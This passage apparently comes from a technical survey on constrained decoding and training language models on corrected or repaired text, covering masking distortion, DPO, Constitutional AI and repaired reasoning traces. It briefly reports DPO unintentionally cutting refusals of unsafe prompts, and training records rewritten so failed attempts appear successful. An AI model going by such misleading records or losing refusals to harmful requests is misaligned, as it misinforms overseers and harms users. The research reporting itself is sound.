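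Masking ignores how likely each allowed token is to lead to a valid ending. Let $\phi(y_{\le t})$ be the probability that the unrestricted model, continuing from $y_{\le t}$, finishes with a valid text. Park and colleagues call this *expected future grammaticality*, and later work calls it *future validity*. To sample from the conditioned distribution, the software would have to choose each token with probability proportional to

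$$p_t(y_t) \cdot \phi(y_{\le t})$$

Masking replaces $\phi$ with 1 for every allowed token. In the example, $\phi$ is 1 after the bracket and 0.01 after the comma. Nie, Meng and colleagues prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) that masking is exact at a given step only if all allowed tokens have the same future validity.

They also measured the distortion in Qwen3-8B as the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The share ranged from 17% to 68% for several small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings each. It was 99.6% for balanced brackets 16 characters long, an extreme case because the unrestricted model would write a valid string only about once in ten million attempts.

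Conditioning on validity isn't always what a developer wants, though. Suppose the schema limits the list to three items. The mask then repairs the output during generation by blocking the comma after the 3 and forcing the bracket, so 70% of the samples are right. Conditioning on validity gives only 25%, because the policy tends to add a stray comma to its right answers and not to its wrong ones. Conditioning preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid texts, including the effects of any accidental link between right answers and invalid formatting.

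### Correcting the distortion

*Rejection sampling*, which draws complete outputs and discards the invalid ones, samples exactly from the conditioned distribution. The average number of draws per valid output is one divided by the probability that a draw is valid, which is about 2.5 for the JSON list and ten million for the brackets.

Park and colleagues' remedy, *adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures* (ASAp), uses earlier samples to improve its estimates of $\phi$. It starts with $\phi$ set to 1 everywhere, which is ordinary masking. After each sample, it works backwards through the text and replaces the estimate at each position with the probability-weighted average of the estimates for the possible next tokens, counting blocked tokens as zero. Suppose the first sample is `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, and only 1% of the probability after the last comma was on valid tokens. The algorithm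 lowers that comma's estimate to 0.01. The next time sampling reaches the 3, the chance of a comma after it falls from 86% to about 6%.

ASAp's estimates converge to the true values, but often slowly. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems. On two families of programming problems, ASAp came closer to the conditioned distribution than masking did, but correct programs did not always become more common. In one string-processing problem, ASAp gave 1,588 correct samples and masking gave 12. In another, ASAp gave 69 and masking gave 363, because masking happened to favour the most likely output. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp has to encounter each kind of error before it can avoid it, so it is about as slow as rejection sampling when there are very many possible errors.

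Other methods correct the samples with weights. Multiplying the masked probabilities of all the tokens in a valid text gives

$$\tilde\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

so masking overproduces texts that pass through steps with little valid mass. Importance-weighted sampling draws several masked outputs, gives each the weight $\prod_t Z_t$, and picks among them in proportion to these weights. The four-item list gets a weight of 0.01 and the other two valid lists get 1, which restores their relative frequencies. *Sequential Monte Carlo* applies the weights during generation. It extends many partial outputs in parallel, and from time to time it drops those with low weights and copies those with high ones. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead starts from a valid output and revises it repeatedly, with the revisions gradually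 approaching the conditioned distribution. All these methods need extra generation for every request.

Work from 2026 tries to move this burden to an earlier stage. One approach pairs the language model with a simpler model for which software can exactly compute the probability of a valid ending. According to Özgü and colleagues, training a stand-in for the whole language model takes a lot of computation and limits which constraints the method can handle.

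Their own method, SHIM, learns only the correction. They draw 1,000 unrestricted outputs for each grammar, label every token by whether its finished output was valid, and train a small model to predict that label from the parser state, the lexer state and the token. During generation, they multiply each allowed token's probability by the prediction. Averaged over their grammars, the full version's divergence from the conditioned distribution was between a fifth and a quarter of masking's. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

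SHIM learns from outputs that the model finished correctly, so it needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If only one string in ten million were valid, 1,000 samples would almost certainly contain no successes.

Nie and colleagues show that computing future validity exactly is intractable for general grammars, even when the language model is trivially simple. For small finite formats, they can compute it exactly, which removes the distortion. A low-compute estimate that looks one token ahead reduced the gap on brackets by only 14% and made some JSON formats worse. They also show that if the estimates are off by at most $\delta$ and the average future validity under masking is $\bar\phi$, the error in the next-token distribution is at most $\delta/(\bar\phi - \delta)$. With $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is about 2% when $\bar\phi$ is 0.5, but it rises to 100%, which is no guarantee, when $\bar\phi$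 is 0.02.

Each update in preference training changes the policy, and with it the probability that a given token leads to a valid output. A correction that ASAp or SHIM learned earlier in the run therefore gradually goes out of date. Importance weights avoid this because they are computed from the current policy's valid mass.

### Does the constraint make answers worse?

In 2024, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that format restrictions hurt reasoning. They gave several models reasoning problems and compared free text, a plain request for JSON, and the "JSON mode" of commercial services, which they assumed to be constrained decoding. A language model extracted the final answers, so broken formatting cost little. They also tested a newer service that enforces a full schema. The accuracies for GPT-4o mini, in percent, were:

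| Task | Free text | Asked for JSON | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 83.1 | 84.7 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

Scores varied by several points with the wording of the prompt, so the smaller differences mean little. On school mathematics, asking for JSON in the prompt lowered scores as much as JSON mode did, so the mask can't fully explain the drop. Field order also caused some of the drop. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before doing any reasoning. A schema that puts the reasoning first would prevent this. On classification tasks, where the model only had to pick a label, JSON mode often matched or beat free text.

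*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss to a lack of room for reasoning. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model must do all its computation before its first token. The paper proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, a model of fixed depth restricted in this way cannot decide whether a path connects two points in an arbitrary graph. A model that can write out intermediate steps first can solve such problems. The proof covers only grammars with a finite number of outputs.

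CRANE therefore lets the model reason freely until it writes an opening marker, applies the grammar until the closing marker, and then lifts it again. On word problems whose answers are formulas, the accuracies in percent included:

| Model | Answer only, free | Answer only, constrained | Reasoning, free | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
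| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

The first two columns are the best evidence that the mask itself did little harm. Adding the constraint to answer-only generation changed accuracy by −1 to +5 points across the nine models tested. On a logic task whose grammar allowed reasoning inside comments, all three models scored higher with full constraint than with free reasoning, by 0.5 to 9 points.

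Biagiola and colleagues found that grammars and checkers can also do harm by rejecting valid output. They tested a constraint that enforces TypeScript's syntax and types but does not support every feature of the language. On one set of programming problems, the constraint reduced the share that Qwen-2.5-32B solved from 82.3% to 72.3%. Five other models also did worse under the constraint, except in two cases where the difference was not significant.

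One unconstrained solution called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows. The constraint blocks calls to functions that have not been defined yet, so the constrained model wrote `is` and then had to continue with the built-in `isNaN`. The resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers. The constraint would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without it.

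The TOML experiment separates the effect of constraining from the effect of constraining badly. Biagiola and colleagues compared a complete grammar with one that differed only in forbidding a space before the equals sign. The figures are the percentages of files that matched the reference exactly:

| Model | Unconstrained | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
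| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar greatly helped the small model but didn't help the largest, which made almost no syntax errors without it. Qwen-2.5-32B gained little because 66 of its 102 invalid files repeated a key, which a grammar can't prevent. The strongest model lost 97% of its score when the grammar forbade a single optional space, mostly because it ran out of time. Forbidding comments had no such effect, so it is hard to predict which omissions from a grammar will matter.

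These results support constrained decoding if the grammar leaves room for reasoning and accepts everything valid that the model is likely to write. JSON schemas can meet both conditions fairly easily, but type systems and large programming languages often can't meet the second. The model can also adapt to the constraint. Biagiola and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-32B with GRPO, rewarding any program that the TypeScript constraint accepted, and its constrained score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%. But Gemma-2-2B's unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%, probably because the reward did not depend on whether the program worked.

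### What forced samples do to preference data

Distorted samples cause more trouble in training than in a single reply, because the developer pays for labels on them and then updates the policy using those labels. Suppose a developer draws pairs of lists from the masked policy in the JSON example and asks people which is better. In 84% of the pairs, at least one list is `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, which the unrestricted policy almost never writes. In 36%, both lists are `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, so there is nothing to compare. Only 6% compare the right list with `[1, 2, 4]`, the content mistake that the policy makes without the mask. That share would be 36% if the pairs came from the policy's distribution conditioned on validity.

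If the product uses the same mask, users will get the four-item list 60% of the time, so the labels address a real fault. Training could then teach the policy to avoid the comma that leads to that list, though this depends on which probabilities the update uses. If the product runs without the mask, most of the labels concern texts that users will hardly ever see.

Real models usually show a milder effect. Biagiola and colleagues compared the probabilities the unrestricted model assigned to programs written with and without the TypeScript constraint. The constrained programs were significantly less probable on 22% of problems at a low sampling temperature (a setting that controls randomness) and on 16% at a temperature of 1. Most of the other problems showed no clear difference. The least probable programs were largely those that ran out of time or tokens. When both methods solved a problem,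 their programs were about equally probable.

A developer can find the forced samples by logging the valid mass at every step. A very small value means the mask blocked nearly all the tokens the policy was likely to choose, as it did after the comma. The developer can then exclude those outputs from the preference data, or at least count them before paying for labels.

### Verbatim quotes in GopherCite

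*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system that combined constrained decoding with training on human preferences. GopherCite is a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that answers questions and backs each answer with a quotation from a web page. It writes the answer, the page's title and the quotation in a fixed order between special markers.

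These markers determined which constraint applied. The model could write any claim in its answer, but for the title it had to copy the title of a document in its prompt. Inside the supporting quotation, the mask allowed only tokens that continued a passage from those documents, started a new quoted passage, or ended the quotation, so the quoted text was verbatim.

DeepMind first needed the constraint to create training data. Given a few examples in the prompt, the original model found decent evidence but often failed to copy it exactly, especially when the quotation was long. The team therefore used constrained sampling to produce candidate answers, and human raters picked the good ones. After just 60 steps of supervised training on such examples, the model copied quotations exactly about 75% of the time without the constraint.

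GopherCite apparently kept constrained sampling on during reinforcement learning. Menick and colleagues also penalized raw outputs with malformed syntax, a wrong title, or an inexact, empty or very short quotation. They write that this penalty "was required even with constrained sampling", because their implementation was an incomplete prototype. Their description of the training does not specify whether the updates used masked or unmasked probabilities.

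An exact quotation can still be poor evidence. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, raters judged 20.7% of the original model's answers plausible and supported when it generated quotations under a constraint that kept them exact. The figure was 42.1% when software instead searched the page for the sentences most similar to the finished answer, but that method also chose among eight samples, so the comparison isn't clean. Supervised training raised the 20.7% to 36.4%, reinforcement learning raised it to 46.3%, and choosing the best of 16 samples with the reward model raised it to 66.9%.

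## The case for training on the corrected text

Constrained decoding made GopherCite's quotations exact, but it could not make them good evidence. No grammar can correct a wrong number or make dangerous advice safe. Scores are limited in a different way, because a low reward doesn't show which part of an answer was bad or what should have replaced it. A correction shows both, whether it comes from a repair library, a person or another model. Some developers therefore train the policy on the corrected text.

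Training on corrected text is off-policy, because the policy did not write the target in reply to the prompt. The substitution rule examined earlier puts repaired text into an update built for the policy's own samples. Most of the methods here instead use supervised training or DPO, whose losses accept text from any source. Zhao and colleagues note that outside text can expose a model to behavior it would not yet reliably produce. If a policy writes the clean version of an answer once in a million attempts, reinforcement learning will almost never have a success to reward, but training on a single corrected example still pushes the policy directly towards that version.

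### Imitating a revision

The best-known case is a method from the AI company Anthropic, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used to make an assistant less harmful without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts written to provoke bad answers:

1. The model answers. Asked for help with hacking into a neighbor's wifi, it recommends an app.
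2. A fixed instruction asks the model to criticize its answer under one of 16 written principles, drawn at random.
3. Another instruction asks for a rewrite. The new answer calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it.
4. The software drops the first answer and the critique, and stores the original prompt with the revision.

The team ran four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each of 182,831 prompts, producing about 731,000 revisions. To preserve helpfulness, they added about 271,000 of the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the mixture.

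Step 4 makes the training off-policy, even though one model wrote all the text. The model was likely to produce the revision with the critique in its context, and training makes it likely to produce the revision from the prompt alone.

Reward models trained on human comparisons rated the responses as more harmless but less helpful after each round of revision. The first revision removed most of the harm. Crowdworkers judged the model trained on revisions less harmful than the helpful-only assistant, but more harmful than an assistant trained with reinforcement learning on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They judged it less helpful than either. Anthropic then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which made it significantly more harmless. The main benefit of training on revisions first was that the model did not have to discover acceptable answers by trial and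 error during reinforcement learning.

### What one edit teaches under DPO

Supervised training raises the probability of every token in a revision, including all those that the original already had right. A preference pair, with the original as the rejected answer and its revision as the chosen one, works differently. Take the clean list `{"items": [1, 2, 3]}` as $y_c$ and the version with the stray comma as $y_r$. The DPO loss depends on each answer's rise in log-probability over the reference model, written $\ell(y)$ here. This rise is a sum over tokens, where $p_t$ is the policy's probability for the token at position $t$, given the text before it, and $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's:

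$$\ell(y) = \sum_t \big(\log p_t - \log p_t^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Both answers contain the same tokens in the same contexts up to the 3, so the terms for those tokens are identical and cancel in $\ell(y_c) - \ell(y_r)$. Their gradients cancel too. The cancellation is exact for any network at any point in training.

The training signal begins at the first token where the two answers differ, which is a closing bracket in one and a comma in the other. If each mark is its own token, both log-probabilities come from the same distribution, so the gradient of their difference is +1 for the bracket's logit, −1 for the comma's and 0 for every other token's. If training raises the bracket's logit by 4 relative to the comma's, the odds of bracket to comma rise from 1:6 to about 9:1. With $\beta = 0.1$, this only lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.51, so DPO continues to raise the bracket's logit relative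 to the comma's.

The gradients on later tokens don't cancel, because their contexts differ. In the rejected answer, a closing bracket follows the comma, and DPO makes that bracket less likely there. This slightly favours adding a fourth number, which would make the list valid but wrong. The effect is tiny in this example because the policy already closes the list 99% of the time after the comma. The gradient on a token's own logit is one minus its probability, so it is 0.01 for the bracket, compared with 1 at the token where the two answers first differ.

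Training on this pair doesn't teach the policy to write 1, 2 and 3. In the earlier two-decision example, repaired scoring changed the probabilities of the numbers but not that of the comma. DPO on a repaired pair does the reverse. A developer who wants to train both the numbers and the comma needs a separate signal for content.

The cancellation also offers some protection against reinforcing errors that the repair leaves in place. If the policy wrote `[1, 2, 4,]` and a library deleted the last comma, the chosen answer would still be wrong. Because the 4 appears in both texts, DPO would not reinforce it, but supervised training on the repaired line would. This protection covers only the text before the edit. If the software strips a code fence from the start of an answer, the texts differ from the first token and nothing cancels exactly.

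DPO also does not weight edits by importance. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69 and the same weight in the update, so removing a harmless trailing space counts as much as correcting a dangerous dose. If a developer builds pairs from every automatic repair, many of them may differ only in spacing or punctuation.

### When the editor changes the style too

When a stronger model revises an answer, it rarely changes only the mistake. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo revised answers by the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One answer had miscounted the Parisian restaurants in a table as two out of five. The revision corrected the count to three, but it also dropped a closing question and added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

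Such additions can dominate the loss. Suppose the corrected number contributes 3 to $\ell(y_c) - \ell(y_r)$, while 200 stylistic tokens contribute 0.05 each, or 10 in total. With $\beta = 0.1$, the correction alone would reduce the loss from 0.69 to 0.55, and the stylistic tokens alone would reduce it to 0.31. The model can therefore lower the loss mostly by learning to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's style.

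The remedy that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose for the data is to ask for minimal revisions, a procedure they call CLAIR. They built several sets of pairs from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. Overlap in the table is the number of tokens that the two answers share as a percentage of all the tokens in either. The last two columns give the gain in points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, at the best of 18 checkpoints:

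| Chosen and rejected answers | Overlap | DPO | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision over the model's answer | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Better over worse of two answers by the model | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answer over the model's answer | 24% | −5.00 | +2.45 |

The first and last rows are the most useful comparison because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers in both. Basing its text on the original turned a large loss under DPO into a small gain. But the "minimal" revisions still differed from the originals by 1,108 characters on average, so they were not small edits.

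The +7.65 comes from a different loss, *APO-zero*:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(y_c)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(y_r)\big)$$

APO-zero separately raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, while DPO only widens the gap between them. Its advantage over DPO was much smaller on a later version of the benchmark with different questions, where it gained 5.95 points against DPO's 5.05. Picking the best checkpoint by its test score also inflates all of these gains. Averaged over all checkpoints, APO-zero on revisions gained 2.93 points on the first version and 4.39 on the second, still the best averages in the study. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, training on pairs of the model's own answers worked better than training on revisions.

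### When the chosen text also loses probability

DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen answer as well as the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability shifts to other answers, which may be worse.

In one experiment, small models answered in a single token whether they agreed with a statement, and DPO trained them to prefer one answer over another. When No was preferred over Never, the probability of No in one model, OLMo-1B, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and Yes was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

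The bracket in the JSON example could only gain, because the calculation gave every token an independent logit. In a real model, a token's logit is the inner product of a vector for that token and a *hidden state*, a vector that represents the text so far. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose each token's vector is a single number for how strongly the word denies something, with 2 for Never, 1 for No and −1 for Yes. If No is chosen and Never is rejected, the difference is −1, so a step of size one lowers the hidden state by 1. The logit of Never falls by 2, that of No falls by 1, and that of Yes rises by 1. The step makes No more likely relative to Never, as intended, but it also makes Yes more likely relative to both.

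The same thing happened with whole answers. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of answers to unsafe prompts and marked refusals as preferable to compliance. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the share of prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the share for Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. A developer who pairs each refusal with a politer revision of it would create the same kind of data.

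It is unclear how much this threatens pairs that differ by a single edit. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites earlier work in which DPO lost accuracy on pairs with small edit distances. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement in two common preference datasets, while a measure based on hidden states predicted it well. But the two answers in those datasets usually come from separate attempts at the prompt, so the finding does not show that near-identical pairs are safe from displacement.

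In *TAB-PO* (2026), Fodeh, Ma and colleagues studied such pairs in a task that involves extracting labelled terms and their relations from a text as JSON. The chosen answer is the correct record, and the rejected one is a valid copy with a realistic error, such as a wrong label or a missing entry. They describe two problems with DPO. Much of its update goes to brackets and field names instead of the few tokens that matter, and correct but rare labels can lose probability while the gap between the answers grows.

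Developers have several remedies:

- **Filtering.** Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the most distinct hidden states. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the refusal rates dropped again.
- **Adding supervised training on the chosen answer.** In the same experiment this also prevented the drop, though refusal rates rose less than with filtering.
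- **Protecting uncertain tokens.** Fodeh and colleagues add a supervised term only for chosen tokens to which the model gives low probability. On a collection of scientific texts, scores for labels and relations rose by 11.59% relative to supervised training alone, and the method beat the strongest DPO variants in every comparison.
- **Weakening the penalty on useful tokens.** Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, check whether lowering a rejected token would also hurt the chosen answers, and reduce its penalty if so. The average over 11 benchmarks rose by 0.97 points compared with DPO.

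In the last method, Dutulescu and colleagues' formula gives each rejected token a weight between about 0.27 and 0.73 and every chosen token a weight of 1. The shared opening of a near-identical pair therefore no longer cancels, and the update makes it more likely. This counteracts displacement but removes the protection described above, because a wrong number in both texts would also become more likely.

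### Users as editors

Writing assistants collect revisions at no extra cost whenever someone edits a draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to learn from these logs: imitating the edited text, pairing it with the draft for DPO, and using the amount of editing as a penalty in reinforcement learning. The paper analyzes all three and tests the first two.

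According to their theory, imitation is limited because people often stop editing before a text is ideal. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest probability with which a user turns a draft into the ideal text, and measure the distance between two distributions, as before, by the share of probability that would have to move. Under their assumptions, editing reduces the distance to the ideal policy to at most $1 - \gamma$ times its original value. If the drafts are at distance 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.6, the edited texts are within 0.2. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the bound is only 0.45, and collecting more such edits does not improve it. The guarantee for DPO does not have this remaining distance, because DPO treats an edit as better than the draft without treating it as ideal. However, it requires drafts varied enough to compare the policies that training might produce.

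The experiments use tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), in which a language model plays a user with hidden preferences, such as brief text in bullet points. A "strong" user edits for all the preferences at once and a "weak" one for a random few. Misra and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails from each user. They then measured how much the strong user still had to change, relative to the length of the draft (lower is better):

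| Training | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, imitation was barely better than no training on the weak user's summaries. DPO did worse than no training on the strong user's summaries. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with imitation, tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of tokens, so the software cut off every method's output once it had repeated 200 characters.

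Combining the losses is another form of the supervised remedy for displacement, and it helped a great deal on summaries. On emails from the weak user, it did much worse than DPO alone. Misra and colleagues suggest that they may have balanced the losses poorly, since they chose the balance using a validation loss that does not necessarily track the amount of editing. Real users may also edit less consistently than a language model with a list of preferences.

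### Repairing reasoning traces

In reinforcement learning, an agent can correct a mistake partway through an attempt. For example, an agent solving a mathematics problem might run a Python program, get an error message, fix the program and reach the right answer. GRPO would reward the faulty program as much as the fixed one.

In *CLEANER*, Xu, Chen and Li (2026) rewrite the record before the policy trains on it. When a program fails, the model sees the error message and gets up to three attempts to fix it. Once a version runs, the software replaces the failed program with it and deletes the error. If the two programs are at least 50% similar, the original reasoning stays. Otherwise, the reasoning from the repair attempt replaces it so that the text still matches the code. The policy then trains on a record in which its first attempt appears to have succeeded.

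This is the substitution rule applied to a model's own repairs. Suppose the first program works 30% of the time and the model fixes 80% of the failures. Once the fixed programs replace the failed ones, 86% of records contain a working first program. The training code recomputes each fixed program's probability without the error message in the context, but this does not correct for how often fixed programs now appear.

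The gains depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. These are the percentages of problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved in AIME, a yearly American mathematics contest:

| Learning rate | Records | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | As they happened | 66.9 | 63.3 |
| 0.000001 | Repaired | 70.8 | 64.2 |
| 0.000002 | As they happened | 66.7 | 59.4 |
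| 0.000002 | Repaired | 72.7 | 67.1 |

The main comparison uses the higher rate, at which ordinary training did worse on the 2025 problems. With each method at its better rate, the gains are about 6 and 4 points. The repair step was also left on when the repaired models were tested.

Xu and colleagues also tried to use the discarded programs. They paired each failed program with its fix and added a DPO loss on those tokens alone. The model got slightly better at fixing snippets, but it solved no more problems overall, and training eventually collapsed. They suspect that many failures began in the reasoning before the program, which this loss did not cover.

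*CausalOPD* (2026) therefore looks for the first wrong step. A checker labels each step of the model's reasoning as verified, violated or unresolved. The method keeps everything before the first violation as fixed context, generates replacements for the rest, and applies the loss only to the replaced part. Dutulescu and colleagues describe a DPO counterpart, Step-DPO, which contrasts a right and a wrong continuation of the same correct opening. Both methods need a person or model that can reliably find the error.

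A policy trained only on records with the errors deleted gets no practice at recovering from mistakes, so Xu and colleagues left 30% of the records unrepaired for their 7-billion-parameter model. *MiRL* (2026), which trains agents that work in a command-line terminal, instead restarts the agent just after a recorded misstep and lets it continue. To do so, it reruns the recorded commands in a fresh environment and discards the case unless every command returns the same output as before. The policy writes everything after the restart, so that part is on-policy.

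### Text the policy would not have written

Imitation can ask too much of a model. A correction from a much stronger editor may rely on phrasing, or on leaps of reasoning, that the policy would hardly ever produce. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, measure this with a *consistency weight*:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

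The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the denominator is 0.58, so the more likely token has a ratio of 1.21 and the other 0.52. The weight is the geometric mean of these ratios over the text. It is near 1 for the policy's own samples and lower for text that the policy is unlikely to produce.

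The study trained Gemma-2-9B with DPO on answers from four sources. For every prompt it collected five answers, scored them with a reward model, and used the best and worst as a pair. The stronger model was Qwen2.5-72B. The last two columns give the percentage of wins against versions of GPT-4 on two benchmarks, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

| Source of the answers | Reward | Consistency | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
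|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Stronger model | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Stronger model's first few words, continued by the policy | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |
| Stronger model's answer, rewritten by the policy | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |

Continuation captured most of the improvement in reward with almost no loss of consistency. The borrowed opening was only two to eight tokens long. In one case, the policy on its own refused to describe a specific event, but it wrote a full story after the borrowed opening "A few years ago".

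Rewriting lost far more consistency, even though the policy wrote the rewritten answers itself. It could see the stronger model's answer as it wrote them, but training presented them as replies to the prompt alone. The revisions in *Constitutional AI* were also written with context that was missing in training. None of the four sources matches CLAIR, where the stronger model edits the policy's draft, so the table doesn't show how much consistency that would lose.

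Weighting the DPO loss by consistency, a method called WPO, raised the AlpacaEval score for the rewritten answers from 68.4 to 75.7. This was higher than the 73.1 for continuation with the same weighting, though continuation stayed ahead on Arena-Hard. The improvement did not carry over to Llama-3-8B, where adding the weights to continuation cut the AlpacaEval score from 50.6 to 37.4.

The harm from surprising text also depends on how much training the policy has already had. When Wang and colleagues used a Mistral model with little earlier post-training, the stronger model's answers worked clearly better than the Mistral model's own.

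For problems that the policy almost never solves, *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) places the opening of a correct solution in the context and applies reinforcement learning only to the policy's continuation. The opening makes success possible, but the policy is not trained to imitate it.

### Mistakes by the editor

A correction can be wrong, and a model trained on it then learns the error. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated criticisms, even though the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference to harmlessness, so its errors probably did little damage there. CLEANER requires only that a repaired program run, so a fix that hides the error and returns a wrong number would enter the training data, and only the reward for the final answer could penalize it.

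DPO has little effect on an error that the editor missed before the first edit, as shown above, but it trains the policy to prefer one that the editor introduced. For example, if a repair library fills a missing field with a default value, DPO teaches the policy to write that default.

*CausalOPD* keeps the editor's replacement only if it fixes the violated step, contains no violated or unresolved steps of its own, and reaches a conclusion consistent with the reference. This check is feasible where answers have references, but much harder for advice or prose.

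An editor can also be accurate and still write worse answers than the policy. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. For such data they propose *APO-down*, a loss that lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected answer's more. It raised the MixEval-Hard score by 2.70 points, compared with 1.10 for DPO. On GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, which were better than the policy's answers, the same loss lowered the score by 1.05 points. A developer has to know whether the editor is better than the policy before choosing how to train on its corrections, and this may change as the policy improves.

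## Which probabilities should the update use when sampling was restricted?

Constrained decoding, like a correction, can produce text that the policy would rarely write by itself. Each token sampled this way has one probability under the unrestricted model and another under the masked sampler. The second is higher whenever the mask blocked a token that the model might have chosen. The policy-gradient formula uses the logarithm of the token's probability, and training code will run with either probability.

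After sampling from the masked policy, a developer can *keep the mask* in the update and compute the probability over the allowed tokens only, or *drop the mask* and use the unrestricted model's probability. Developers who keep it want the update to use the distribution that produced the samples. Those who drop it don't want a text to look likely just because the grammar blocked every alternative. The choice changes what the policy learns about the blocked tokens.

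### How the valid mass links the two probabilities

Masking divides an allowed token's probability $p_t$ by the valid mass $Z_t$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p_t(y_t) = \log \tilde p_t(y_t) + \log Z_t$$

Gradients add up in the same way. Multiplying by the advantage turns the left side into the update with the mask dropped:

$$A_t \nabla \log p_t(y_t) = A_t \nabla \log \tilde p_t(y_t) + A_t \nabla \log Z_t$$

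The first term on the right is the update with the mask kept. The second term is the same whichever allowed token the sampler drew, and it raises the valid mass when the advantage is positive and lowers it when negative. So if the update drops the mask, the policy learns to write valid tokens in answers that score well and invalid ones in answers that score badly.

If the update keeps the mask, the logits of blocked tokens do not enter $\tilde p_t$, so they get no gradient. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) illustrates this with four equally likely game moves. The agent plays the first and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient on the four logits is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). If the rules forbid the third move and the update keeps the mask, the gradient is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). The paper also proves that this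 masked update is the true policy gradient of the masked policy, because in any given state the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that, because of the zero, a valid action that turns out badly loses probability while an invalid action loses none, even though the invalid action would have been worse.

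### The three-answer example with B blocked

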